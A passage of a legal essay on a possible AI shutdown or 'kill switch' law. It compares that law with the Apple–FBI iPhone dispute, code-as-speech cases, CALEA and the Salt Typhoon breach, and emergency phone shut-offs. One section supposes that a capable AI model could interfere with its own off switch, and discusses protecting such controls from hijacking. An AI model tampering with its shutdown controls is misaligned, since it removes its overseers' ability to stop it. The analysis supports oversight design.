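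The FBI could not write the software itself, because an iPhone runs only programs that carry Apple's electronic signature. Apple would have to write and sign a weakened version of iOS, its phone operating system. Pym's order tied the software to the identification number of Farook's phone, and the government argued that a copy altered for another phone would not run because it would lack a valid signature. Apple engineer Erik Neuenschwander replied that once the software existed, Apple or an intruder with enough access could adapt it to another phone of the same model within minutes. FBI Director James Comey told Congress that he would "of course" seek similar orders in other cases.

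The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work, if those orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was, and whether the FBI needed the help. The government said that Apple had kept itself connected to every iPhone by requiring its signature on the phone's software, and that a company of its size could easily do the work. AFP's *Apple's legal arguments* (2016) reported Apple's claim that it would need full-time staff in a new "hacking" department to handle such requests.

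### Apple's speech argument and the government's reply

Apple also argued that writing software is expression. In its reply brief, Apple (2016) pointed out that programmers can accomplish the same task in many ways. They choose a programming language, organise the data, and write comments explaining the code. The company relied on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised reached charities. The Court reasoned that a law making people say something they otherwise would not say is content-based, because it changes the content of their speech. By that reasoning, an order to write unwanted code would face strict scrutiny.

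Apple added that the order forced it to take the government's side in a public debate. In an earlier motion, quoted by iClarified, the company said that by leaving a back door out of iOS 8 it had "announced the value it placed on data security". Apple argued that writing the back door would express the opposite view, and that signing it would endorse code the company considered dangerous. EFF made a similar argument about signatures on behalf of 46 technologists and security researchers. The signature argument is weaker than it sounds, because a signature's main purpose is to let the phone confirm that the software came from Apple.

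The government replied that the order compelled conduct, namely removing the barriers on one phone. It said Apple could word its comments however it liked as long as the software worked, and that nobody outside the company would read the code. Its main authority was *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), in which law schools objected to a law that made them host military recruiters or lose federal funds. Hosting recruiters involved some speech, such as posting notices, but the Supreme Court treated it as incidental to a regulation of conduct. The Court gave the example of a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which regulates conduct even though it requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

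Apple tried to distinguish the law schools' case as one about conditions on federal funding. This argument is weak because the Court had reasoned that Congress could have imposed the requirement directly. Apple's better argument was that if a permissible purpose is enough to turn compelled expression into conduct, officials could make an artist paint a recruiting poster. But a poster works only by communicating with the people who see it, whereas the software the FBI wanted would have worked even if no one read its code.

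Pym had scheduled a hearing for 22 March. The day before, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. On 28 March the government told the court it had the data, and Pym cancelled her order the next day. She therefore never ruled on Apple's objections about speech and the All Writs Act.

### The Brooklyn ruling and CALEA

A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had already refused a similar request. *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (Orenstein, 2016), decided on 29 February 2016, concerned an iPhone that drug agents had seized from Jun Feng, a methamphetamine suspect. Feng had since pleaded guilty, but the government still wanted the data to pursue other people. His phone ran an older version of iOS that Apple could unlock, and Apple had unlocked phones for the government at least 70 times before, so this request did not require it to invent anything.

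Orenstein decided the case on the All Writs Act and found that the order would not be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". He relied partly on CALEA. Congress had specified in CALEA and related statutes which companies must assist investigators and how, and it had exempted information services, several of which Apple provides, including iTunes and iMessage. Orenstein inferred that Congress had chosen not to impose this kind of duty on companies like Apple, though he called the matter "a close call". The government objected that CALEA concerns communications in transit, while Feng's data was stored on his phone. Orenstein answered that Congress had regulated access to stored data in other statutes and had not imposed the duty there either.

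Hurwitz (2017), in *EncryptionCongress mod (Apple + CALEA)*, rejects this use of the statute. He argues that Congress wrote CALEA only to preserve interception at carriers' facilities, and that it has little or nothing to do with whether Apple must help unlock a phone. CALEA's history partly supports him, since the exemption spared companies from designing their systems for wiretaps but not from helping with them. The exemption therefore fits the San Bernardino order, which required new software, better than the Brooklyn request that Orenstein was deciding.

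Orenstein had a broader reason that did not depend on CALEA. Congress had held hearings on whether to require companies to give police this kind of access, but had not done so. He reasoned that, on the government's theory, courts could issue such orders even if every member of Congress had voted against a bill to authorise them, because no law would forbid them. Orenstein considered that result absurd and probably unconstitutional, since it would let judges give the executive a power that the legislature had refused. He also found that the three factors from the 1977 case favoured Apple. Unlike the telephone company, Apple was not a public utility and did not own the equipment used in the crime.

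The government asked a district judge, Margo Brodie, to review Orenstein's decision. In April someone supplied the passcode, and Brodie dismissed the application as moot, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. Orenstein's reasoning does not bind other courts.

Orenstein's ruling would also help an AI developer only if Congress had not acted. If Congress considered a kill switch bill and declined to pass it, and prosecutors then asked a court to order a developer to build the switch anyway, the developer could cite the ruling. The developer would lose that objection if Congress passed the bill. Apple itself told Pym that the public and its elected representatives should settle the dispute. The government noted the tension in this position, since Apple also claimed that the Constitution forbade the order, and a constitutional bar would presumably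 prevent Congress from requiring the same thing.

### When code counts as speech

Apple drew on appeals court decisions often summed up as "code is speech". In those cases, the government or a private company had tried to stop people from publishing software.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code for his encryption method, but export rules required him to get a licence first. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code. The Ninth Circuit held that source code was expressive as cryptographers used it, because they relied on it to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it.

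A second professor challenged the same rules in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) because he wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth by protecting source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes computers do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back to the trial judge to apply it.

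In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs online, under a federal law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with one another through code, even object code. It still upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, because the law applied to the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a film, and that ability is not speech. The court also held that the First Amendment never protects code purely as instructions to a computer.

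These decisions gave Apple less support than the slogan suggests. They protected people who wanted to share code, and the two courts that chose a level of scrutiny chose intermediate scrutiny. Apple needed *Riley* to reach strict scrutiny, and no appeals court had applied *Riley* to software in this way.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit narrowed the idea further. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who lack a manufacturer's licence. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code". Anyone who claims protection must show that the restricted use of the code involves communicating ideas. It is not enough that the use can teach somebody something.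 She gave the example of robbing a bank, which can show someone how to rob a bank but is not a First Amendment right. She also rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, because a score, unlike a program, has no purely functional use.

The law journal comment *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) says the ruling created a new five-factor test. A court must consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. The judges did not apply the test to the gun files because the company had not explained what most of them were or did and had turned down a chance to add those details. The ruling leaves open whether files for printing a gun are protected.

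Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said the decision improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, because the court accepted that some code is covered. But the decision hurts a company whose code only operates a machine, because that company now has to prove that the code expresses something. In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take it, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. Krause's opinion does not bind the D.C. Circuit.

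### Does an off switch say anything?

An off switch for a hosted AI model sends commands to machines. Under *Corley*, the First Amendment does not protect those commands insofar as they instruct a computer. Under Krause's test, the developer would have to identify an idea that the switch communicates to someone, and it is hard to think of one.

A shutdown duty might not compel anyone to write code. If the law sets only a result, a developer may be able to meet it with commands it already uses to manage its servers, or with a switch on the power supply. Apple, by contrast, could comply with Pym's order only by creating and signing new software.

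The developer's best argument is that its engineers might have to make the same kinds of choices that Apple described. Stopping a large AI system quickly and completely may be difficult, and the engineers might have to redesign how the model runs across thousands of processors. A developer that had publicly opposed government control over AI could add that the law makes it build its opponents' view into its own product, and *Riley* would then support strict scrutiny.

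This argument is too broad. A car manufacturer that had campaigned against seat belts could use it to refuse to install them. It would also undermine CALEA's requirement that equipment makers supply interception software. No court has ruled on a speech challenge to CALEA, but judges would probably hesitate to adopt a theory that threatened so much ordinary regulation. A company that has to comply with a law also remains free to criticise it, as the Supreme Court told the law schools.

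A developer's compelled-speech argument is stronger if the law affects how the model responds as well as requiring a shutdown switch. In February 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to remove safety guardrails from its Claude models for military use or lose a $200 million contract and be labelled a supply-chain risk. *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) compares this dispute with Apple's refusal. Guardrails determine which requests a model will answer, so a developer could plausibly argue that an order to remove them dictates its editorial choices. Likewise, a shutdown law that required developers to train a model to answer in a certain way when told to stop would be harder to defend than one that required only control over the servers. How much harder would depend on whether a model's answers count as anyone's speech.

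Even if a court decided that writing an off switch involves some expression, *Junger* and *Corley* would support intermediate scrutiny, because the government wants the switch for what it does, not for any message in the code.

A developer would have a more conventional compelled-speech claim if the law made it publish words, such as a statement that its model is dangerous. People would read that statement, as donors heard the fundraisers' disclosures in *Riley*, so the developer could object without proving that code is speech.

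## Salt Typhoon and the security of capabilities built by law

Apple never had to write the software that it warned an intruder could adapt to unlock other iPhones, but telephone companies had been building wiretap access into their networks since the 1990s. In 2024 Americans learned that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into several of those companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. The outcome of neither CALEA lawsuit had depended on whether a capability that Congress requires for the police might also help foreign spies.

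### What the hackers took

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had entered the networks of Verizon, AT&T, Lumen and other companies. Microsoft's security experts named the group Salt Typhoon, according to the House Subcommittee on Military and Foreign Affairs' *Salt Typhoon* (2025). The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) repeats the Journal's report that the hackers may have spent months or longer in equipment that carriers use to answer lawful requests for wiretaps and communications data.

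On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA (2024) confirmed part of this. (CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.) They said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had compromised multiple telecommunications companies and obtained three kinds of material:

1. customers' call records;
2. the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them involved in government or politics;
3. certain information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders.

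Public counts of the victims differ. SecurityWeek reported in January 2025 that the hackers had attacked at least nine American carriers, while FCC chairman Brendan Carr said in November 2025 that they had infiltrated at least eight companies. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the total in the hundreds and adds Viasat, Charter and Windstream to the list. The highest figure may include foreign companies, since Carr also said the campaign had affected dozens of countries.

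T-Mobile largely escaped Salt Typhoon. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system.

### What remains unconfirmed

The third item in the federal statement matters most for CALEA but is the vaguest. The "certain information" that the FBI and CISA mentioned could be the names of people under surveillance, their intercepted calls, or ordinary customer records that police had asked for.

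Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity at Tufts University, points out in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (2024) that China could learn from just the names in a list of wiretap orders which of its agents the United States had detected and which it had missed. She wrote that the breach "almost certainly occurred as a result of" CALEA, but acknowledged that no technical details had come out. The public evidence does not establish that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems, or that they used those systems to listen to calls.

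The hackers' purpose is also uncertain. Congressional testimony published as CSIS's *Communications Networks Safety and Security* suggests that they may have planted code to disrupt the networks later, in addition to spying on them. A House investigation in August 2026 found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and data-centre space in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup* reports that a researcher at a Chinese state-run institute objected that the investigators had not shown a causal link. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a network's place on a route is weak evidence that its owner took part.

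### The Athens case

An earlier case in Greece is clearer evidence that outsiders can turn a wiretap function against the people it is supposed to protect. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, someone used the wiretap functions in Vodafone Greece's switches to listen to senior officials. Landau puts the number of victims at 100, including the prime minister, the leader of the opposition, and the heads of the interior and defence ministries. The intruders had installed rogue software on a switch whose wiretap interface followed European specifications modelled on CALEA's requirements.

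The Greek case shows that this kind of capability can be abused, and that the victims can include the government that wanted it. CALEA did not apply in Greece, and one case cannot show how often such abuse happens.

### Whether to blame the mandate

Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that CALEA had made the Salt Typhoon hack possible (The Washington Times, 2025). *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025) quotes him as saying that the law's requirements had changed little in three decades while the networks had changed radically. He said this had greatly expanded the "attack surface", meaning everything that carriers must defend against intruders, and called something like Salt Typhoon "inevitable".

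Landau gives several reasons wiretap systems became harder to protect. Carriers may now deliver intercepted calls to police over the internet instead of private lines. They store wiretap orders more centrally, and automation has largely replaced the employees who used to set up each tap. Many smaller carriers also rely on outside firms for interception, so a weakness at one firm could affect several carriers.

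Incentives make this worse. Landau, Blaze and Steven Bellovin had warned years earlier that internet-call companies were unlikely to pay for very secure wiretap software, because their own business did not depend on it. Government oversight did not make up for this. When Landau asked FCC staff in 2011 whether the FCC required security testing of wiretap-capable switches, they eventually told her they had never thought about it. A former technical director at the National Security Agency (NSA) told her the same year that the agency had found security problems in every such switch it had tested. The NSA had tested only switches that manufacturers wanted to sell to the Defense Department, and these were unlikely to be the most carelessly made.

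The usual reply is that carriers neglected basic security. An October 2025 draft order from the FCC states that the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. At a later Senate hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell listed weak passwords, logins that required only one proof of identity, and old flaws that carriers had failed to fix, according to CyberScoop. A federal report that officials withheld from the public had also warned the government about two years before the hack came to light, describing the weaknesses in telephone networks as "perilous" (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*; iTnews, *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*).

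Poor security better explains how the hackers got in, and it would have exposed call records even without CALEA. That does not fully answer the critics, because a law that requires every carrier to build a sensitive function applies to careless carriers too. Legislators therefore have to judge the mandate by the security that carriers actually provide.

The critics' argument also has a gap. Landau cites a 2013 report that Chinese hackers who broke into Google had reached a database of American surveillance targets. But CALEA does not cover webmail, so it did not require Google to build wiretap access into its email service. Any company that answers many surveillance orders will probably keep records of them, and those records will attract spies. Repealing CALEA would remove the mandated interfaces but not the records.

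### The FCC reverses itself

In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against everyone, including foreign hackers. It relied on CALEA's security section, which requires a court order and an employee's action before any interception in a carrier's switching premises. The FCC reasoned that if only authorised interceptions may take place, carriers must prevent all others. Earlier bills had limited this section to interceptions "court ordered or lawfully authorized", but Congress dropped those words.

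The FCC thought carriers were unlikely to comply with CALEA without basic precautions such as strong passwords, limits on what each employee can access, and prompt repair of known flaws. It wanted these precautions throughout each company, because a weakness in an office system could expose the wiretap systems. It also proposed requiring a much wider group, including broadcasters and satellite companies, to certify every year that they had a security plan.

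Three trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider. On 20 November 2025 a new majority withdrew both the ruling and the proposed rules by two votes to one, the FCC (2025) announced. The final order from the FCC identified three legal errors:

1. The FCC cannot enforce the security section without first adopting rules under it. Only courts can enforce the statute directly.
2. The section covers interception "within its switching premises", not a carrier's whole network.
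3. Courts have generally taken "intercept" to mean capturing a communication as it travels. The precautions the earlier ruling demanded would also protect stored data, which the section does not cover.

CALEA's wording solidly supports the second and third points, but the result is strange. On the new reading, the security section would do little to protect a list of surveillance targets, the kind of record that worried Landau most, because the list is stored data and a carrier may keep it outside its switching premises. The fourth of CALEA's required capabilities does require carriers to protect information about the government's taps, but the FCC had not relied on it in the January ruling. After *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to defer to either of the FCC's readings.

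The majority also considered the January ruling bad policy because it applied the same vague standard to every carrier, whatever its size or risk, and set no priorities for fixing weaknesses. The majority preferred voluntary cooperation, under which carriers had agreed to repair flaws faster, tighten access to their systems, search harder for intruders and share more information.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* replies that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-backed hackers, and argues that Salt Typhoon would not have happened if voluntary cooperation were enough. Gomez had proposed taking public comments and then writing clearer rules, but her colleagues declined. Her proposal would have answered the majority's complaints about vagueness and haste, though not its narrower reading of the statute.

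In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act. It would create a working group of carriers, suppliers, experts and federal agencies to write security practices for the industry within 18 months. The group would review them every two years and after major incidents. According to *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026), carriers could choose whether to follow the practices and whether to have independent assessors certify them. Warner called the bill "a good start", and Cruz praised it for avoiding "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated".

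Even if the bill passes, CALEA will require carriers to make wiretaps possible but give them only a narrow duty to keep intruders out. Legislators could easily repeat this imbalance with AI by specifying what an off switch must do and leaving its security for later. The AI Kill Switch Act partly does this, since its audits begin only after an order.

### A hijacked off switch

When an intruder breaks into a wiretap system, the victims may not notice for months, and the exposure of their secrets cannot be undone. If an intruder seized the off switch of a hosted AI model and used it, users would notice almost immediately, and the developer could eventually restart the model, but everyone who relied on it would lose access in the meantime.

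An attack on a communications system can harm people who had no part in running it. Landau describes a teenager who tampered with a telephone switch in Massachusetts in 1997 and cut off communications at the Worcester airport, which closed for six hours. In 2024 a cyberattack disrupted phone and internet service at a Chicago children's hospital for more than a week. Families struggled to reach doctors, and some patients went to other hospitals. Neither attack involved a wiretap function or an off switch, but a hospital that used an AI model to schedule surgery could suffer similar harm if someone stopped the model.

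An intruder might also disable the off switch and leave the model running. This would be harder to notice, because the developer might not find out until it needed to stop the model in an emergency. A capable AI model with access to the developer's computers might also be able to interfere with its own off switch, which a telephone switch cannot do to its wiretap controls. Developers therefore have to protect the off switch from the model as well as from outsiders.

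A shutdown duty might add less risk than CALEA did. Carriers had no business reason to build wiretap functions, but developers already need to stop their models for repairs and to cut off abusive customers. A law that only required developers to keep those controls working would give intruders little new to attack. The risk would be greater if the law required a single control that stopped every copy of a model at once, or a direct connection that let officials shut models down themselves.

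### Which safeguards would carry over

The requirement that a carrier's own employee activate each tap would suit an AI off switch, because a person who receives a shutdown order can check that it is genuine before acting on it. For wiretap systems, Landau would also require two people to approve access and users to prove their identity with a physical device. Requiring a second person would protect an AI service from one stolen login or one angry employee, but it would also slow an emergency stop. A law could reduce this problem by requiring two people for a complete shutdown and only one for suspending a single customer.

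Congress directed the FCC to make carriers keep secure records of every interception, authorised or not, and submit their security procedures for review. An AI shutdown law could require similar records of every attempt to use or alter a shutdown control, which could reveal tampering before an emergency.

CALEA also requires carriers to isolate one subscriber's calls from everyone else's. The equivalent for AI would be separate controls for each customer, model or data centre, which would limit the damage from a hijacking or a mistaken order.

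CALEA's secrecy requirement would not carry over to AI shutdowns, because it is meant to keep suspects from discovering a wiretap, and users will notice a shutdown at once. They need warning where possible and some other way to continue essential work. CALEA contains no guidance on restoring service, since a wiretap is not supposed to interrupt it.

Blaze's proposed remedies for CALEA, which Muffett quotes, would also need adapting. He wants carriers to leave wiretap functions off by default and enable them only where there is an active tap. This makes sense for surveillance, because police can usually wait while a carrier enables the function, but an emergency off switch has to be ready all the time.

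Blaze also wants rigorous, continuing security tests, and Landau wants engineers to try to break into wiretap systems before and during their use. An off switch needs such tests even more, because engineers must check that it stops the model and that it resists intruders. A full test would interrupt the service, so a developer would probably have to test one part of the system at a time.

A developer could also keep a physical means of disconnection as a backup, like the cable cutter T-Mobile's staff used, because nobody in another country could operate it. But T-Mobile's team had to disconnect only one system in one building. A large AI model may run in several data centres, and each would need trained staff who could act at the same time.

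## Orders that close a medium: phone shut-offs, a bookstore and TikTok

CALEA lets police listen to a call while the callers keep talking. American authorities have also cut off mobile phone service in tunnels and railway stations, closed a bookshop, and ordered TikTok to change owners or shut down. These cases resemble an AI shutdown order more closely than a wiretap does, because a closure can silence people who have done nothing wrong.

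### The President's wartime powers

Since 1934 the President has had the power to close radio stations in an emergency. This power is now in section 606 of title 47, which politicians often call section 706, its number in the Communications Act. According to govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the President may close any radio station and remove its equipment if he considers this necessary for national security or defence. He must either first proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or other national emergency, or be acting to preserve American neutrality.

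The power over wire networks is narrower. It requires a war or a threat of war, and it lapses six months after that ends, or sooner if Congress passes a resolution. Congress added it in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to a report to Congress on the proposal, the President had been able to take over wire and radio systems in the First World War, but that authority had expired. Mobile phones communicate by radio, so a President could argue that the looser rule for radio covers them.

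Section 606 leaves the decision almost entirely to the President. It doesn't require a judge's approval, a hearing or any notice to the owner. If the government takes over a network, it owes the owner just compensation, but the compensation clause mentions only "use or control", not closure, and provides nothing for users. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order can go to prison for a year, or for 20 years if the aim was to injure the United States or help a foreign country. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the powers "sweeping and perhaps troubling".

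CALEA requires companies to build a capability and leaves its use to other laws, whereas section 606 authorises an order without requiring anyone to prepare for it. It is also doubtful that section 606 covers an AI data centre, which mainly computes rather than carrying messages. A President could instead close the lines between the data centre and its customers, which would cut off users but could leave the model running inside.

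### The "internet kill switch" bill

In 2010 senators proposed a more modern emergency power and met fierce opposition. An earlier bill from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe would have let the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks or websites, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010). That clause was unpopular and was dropped, according to BTLJ's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011). In June 2010 Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the President order emergency measures for critical infrastructure during a major cyberattack. Critics called this an "internet kill switch", and the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that the measures could include shutting down internet traffic on private systems.

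Lieberman replied that the President already had any such kill switch under the 1934 Act, in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee. The Department of Homeland Security had just testified that the President would rely on that Act, among other laws, in a cyberattack. The sponsors presented their bill as the more restrained option. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010) lists its limits:

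- Emergency measures would last 30 days at a time, and could continue past 120 days only if Congress approved.
- The President would have to use the "least disruptive means feasible" and notify Congress.
- The bill would cover only systems whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. Officials could not select a system solely because of activity that the First Amendment protects.
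- Owners could propose their own security measures in place of the government's.

These limits would have been a clear improvement on section 606, although none of them required a judge's approval. The sponsors claimed that their bill would make a President less likely to use the older power, but they did not promise to repeal it, so the critics had reason to see the bill as an addition to that power. EPIC's *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010) reported that the committee approved the bill unanimously after adding further limits. The bill never became law. Lieu and Moran have since used the label that Lieberman rejected in the title of their own bill.

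### Cutting mobile service to stop a bomb

After the July 2005 bombings of London's transport system, American authorities feared similar attacks in New York and shut off mobile service in the Lincoln, Holland, Queens and Brooklyn Battery tunnels without warning the carriers or the public. The shutdown caused disorder when people most needed their phones, according to *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a summary by NSTAC, a committee that advises the President on telecommunications.

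The committee recommended a single national process, and in March 2006 a federal communications office approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303). It has four steps:

1. A state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser designates, or the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre decides to shut off service. The area may be one tunnel or a whole metropolitan region.
2. A federal coordinating centre authenticates the request and asks a series of questions to determine whether the shut-off is necessary.
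3. The centre notifies the carriers in the area.
4. When the danger has passed, the centre goes through a similar process to restore service.

One purpose of SOP 303 is to stop people from setting off bombs by radio signal. An AI law could copy some of its sensible features, including a separate office to check that an order is genuine and a plan for restoring service. But Kevin Bankston (2012), a digital-rights lawyer, objected that there is "no court in the loop at all, at any stage". He also complained that Congress had given no clear instructions, since SOP 303 is an administrative procedure, not a statute.

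The public cannot read the questions that the centre asks. EPIC requested the document, SOP 303, in July 2012 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. The department replied that it could find nothing. After an appeal it found the document but withheld most of it, and EPIC sued. Boasberg (2013), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, ruled for EPIC. The department had relied on an exemption for records that could endanger "any individual", but the judge thought it had to identify the people at risk more specifically than as anyone who might one day be near a bomb.

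The D.C. Circuit reversed Boasberg in February 2015. According to the Justice Department's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), the court held that the exemption covers people even if nobody can name them in advance. The government had also warned that criminals who learned the verification methods could impersonate officials and interfere with a shut-off. Kenner (2017) reports that Boasberg then examined a redacted copy and decided that DHS did not have to disclose anything more.

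The lawsuit settled what the government could keep secret, but not whether a shut-off is lawful. The fear of impersonation is a good reason to hide how officials prove their identity, since a forged order could do as much harm as a hijacked off switch. It is a weaker reason to hide the grounds for a shut-off. A law on AI shutdown orders could make the grounds public and keep only the verification methods secret.

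### Cutting mobile service to stop a protest

On 11 August 2011 the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART), the public agency that runs San Francisco's regional railway, cut off mobile service in four underground stations downtown, as EFF described. It expected a protest over fatal shootings by its police. BART owned the underground base stations and cut their power, according to the Digital Media Law Project. The protest never took place, but within days the hacker group Anonymous had shut down one of BART's websites and organised further protests, which led to station closures.

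BART said that protesters had planned to coordinate disruption by phone during rush hour and that it had acted to keep everyone on the platforms safe, according to Next TV's *Public Knowledge Asks FCC to Clarify BART Cell Phone Service Shutdown*. That explanation gives rise to the speech objection, because BART feared that people would tell one another where to gather. Officials in New York had instead feared that someone would use a phone to detonate a bomb, which is not a form of expression. BART, a government agency, stopped people before they could speak, much as a prior restraint does. Other passengers also lost service, including anyone who might have needed to call an ambulance.

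BART could argue that its concern was crowding beside moving trains, not what the protesters wanted to say. It could also argue that it had no obligation to offer mobile service underground. MTTLR's *The BART Cell Phone Shutdown* (2011) raises this second argument and asks whether people acquire a right to the service once an agency provides it. The second argument is less useful for defending an AI shutdown order, because BART was switching off its own equipment and the government would be switching off someone else's.

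Civil liberties groups took the matter to the FCC and, as in the CALEA lawsuits, argued first from a statute. Public Knowledge's *Emergency Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2011) asked the agency to find that BART had violated the Communications Act by deliberately interfering with public access to mobile service. According to Next TV's *FCC to Provide Guidance on Cell Phone Service Interruptions*, the FCC's chairman said that any interruption must clear "a high substantive and procedural bar" and named the First Amendment among the constraints his staff would consider. The agency opened an inquiry in 2012 but appears not to have ruled on the speech question. BART wrote its own policy, which its general manager said would not allow a repeat. EFF believed that the policy still permitted shut-offs in situations the First Amendment clearly protects.

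California later adopted a stricter rule. An early version, reproduced by Public.Law, required government bodies to have a signed court order, subject to an exception, before interrupting communications service to protect public safety or prevent illegal use. The requirement also applied to companies acting at the government's request. If police dealing with a hostage-taker cut off other people's mobile phones as well as his, that counted as an interruption. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) replaced this version with new provisions in the state's Penal Code.

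The current exception, as set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, covers extreme emergencies. Officials who act before getting an order must sign a statement describing the emergency and the service they intend to interrupt, and must send it to the court if they have not applied for an order within six hours. They must usually also post a notice online. Anyone who loses service can ask a court to restore it. If a shut-off would affect every customer in an area, the Governor's emergency office decides whether to ask the federal government to carry it out.

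California's approach would suit an AI emergency better than SOP 303 or a rule that always requires a judge's approval first. A developer could stop a dangerous model at once, and a judge could decide within hours or days whether it should stay off.

### The bookshop

The phone shut-offs produced almost no case law on speech. The Supreme Court's main decision on closing a business that sells speech concerned an adult bookstore in Kenmore, New York. An undercover deputy sheriff reported seeing customers there engage in sexual acts and solicit prostitution. State health law required any place used for prostitution to close for a year, and the district attorney sued to close the store. New York's highest court applied the test from *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, and found the closure broader than necessary.

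In 1986 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three, holding that the First Amendment required no scrutiny of the closure at all. Chief Justice Warren Burger distinguished the case from O'Brien's protest because the sexual activity at the shop had "absolutely no element of protected expression" (*Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc*, 1986). The health law targeted unlawful conduct that had nothing to do with books, and selling books on the same premises did not protect that conduct.

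Burger added that the shop's argument would apply to every legal penalty, because they all burden speech in some way. A man who loses a lawsuit has less money for political advertisements, and a thief in prison cannot give speeches in the park. Burger also doubted that the burden on the shop was severe, since the owner could sell the same books at another address.

Justice O'Connor's example in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* was a newscaster arrested for a traffic violation. The arrest keeps the newscaster off the air, but nobody would expect a judge to consider the First Amendment before upholding it. In a law review article, Coenen (2023) distinguishes the category of general laws in *Arcara* from the category in *O'Brien*, which receives intermediate scrutiny.

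The majority accepted that scrutiny still applies if the penalised conduct was significantly expressive, as O'Brien's was, or if a law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. Its example of the latter was a Minnesota tax on large quantities of paper and ink, which in practice fell on a few newspapers. O'Connor added that she would have treated the case differently if the city had used the health law as a pretext to close a shop because it sold indecent books, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc. (1986)*.

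Justice Harry Blackmun dissented. He thought a state that shuts down a bookshop should at least have to show that it chose the least restrictive way to achieve its aim, and the authorities had not shown that milder measures would fail. New York's highest court later reached a similar result under the state constitution, suggesting that police could instead arrest the offenders or a judge could issue an injunction. A state that ordered an AI model shut down might therefore face a stricter test in its own courts than in federal court.

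*Arcara* is the most useful of these precedents for a government defending a shutdown order, because it could let a court reject a speech challenge without weighing the interests on each side. It would fit best if a general law let courts close any facility used to break into other people's computers, and an AI developer's data centre had been used that way. It is a weaker precedent for a law written only for AI developers, which would begin to resemble the tax on paper and ink if judges regard developers as speakers.

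The bookstore case also differs on its facts, because the prostitution was separate from the bookselling, while an AI model may use the same process to write a poem and to attack a hospital's computers. The bookstore could reopen elsewhere, but an order against a model would normally apply wherever the developer ran it, so users might have no other way to reach it.

### TikTok's choice between sale and closure

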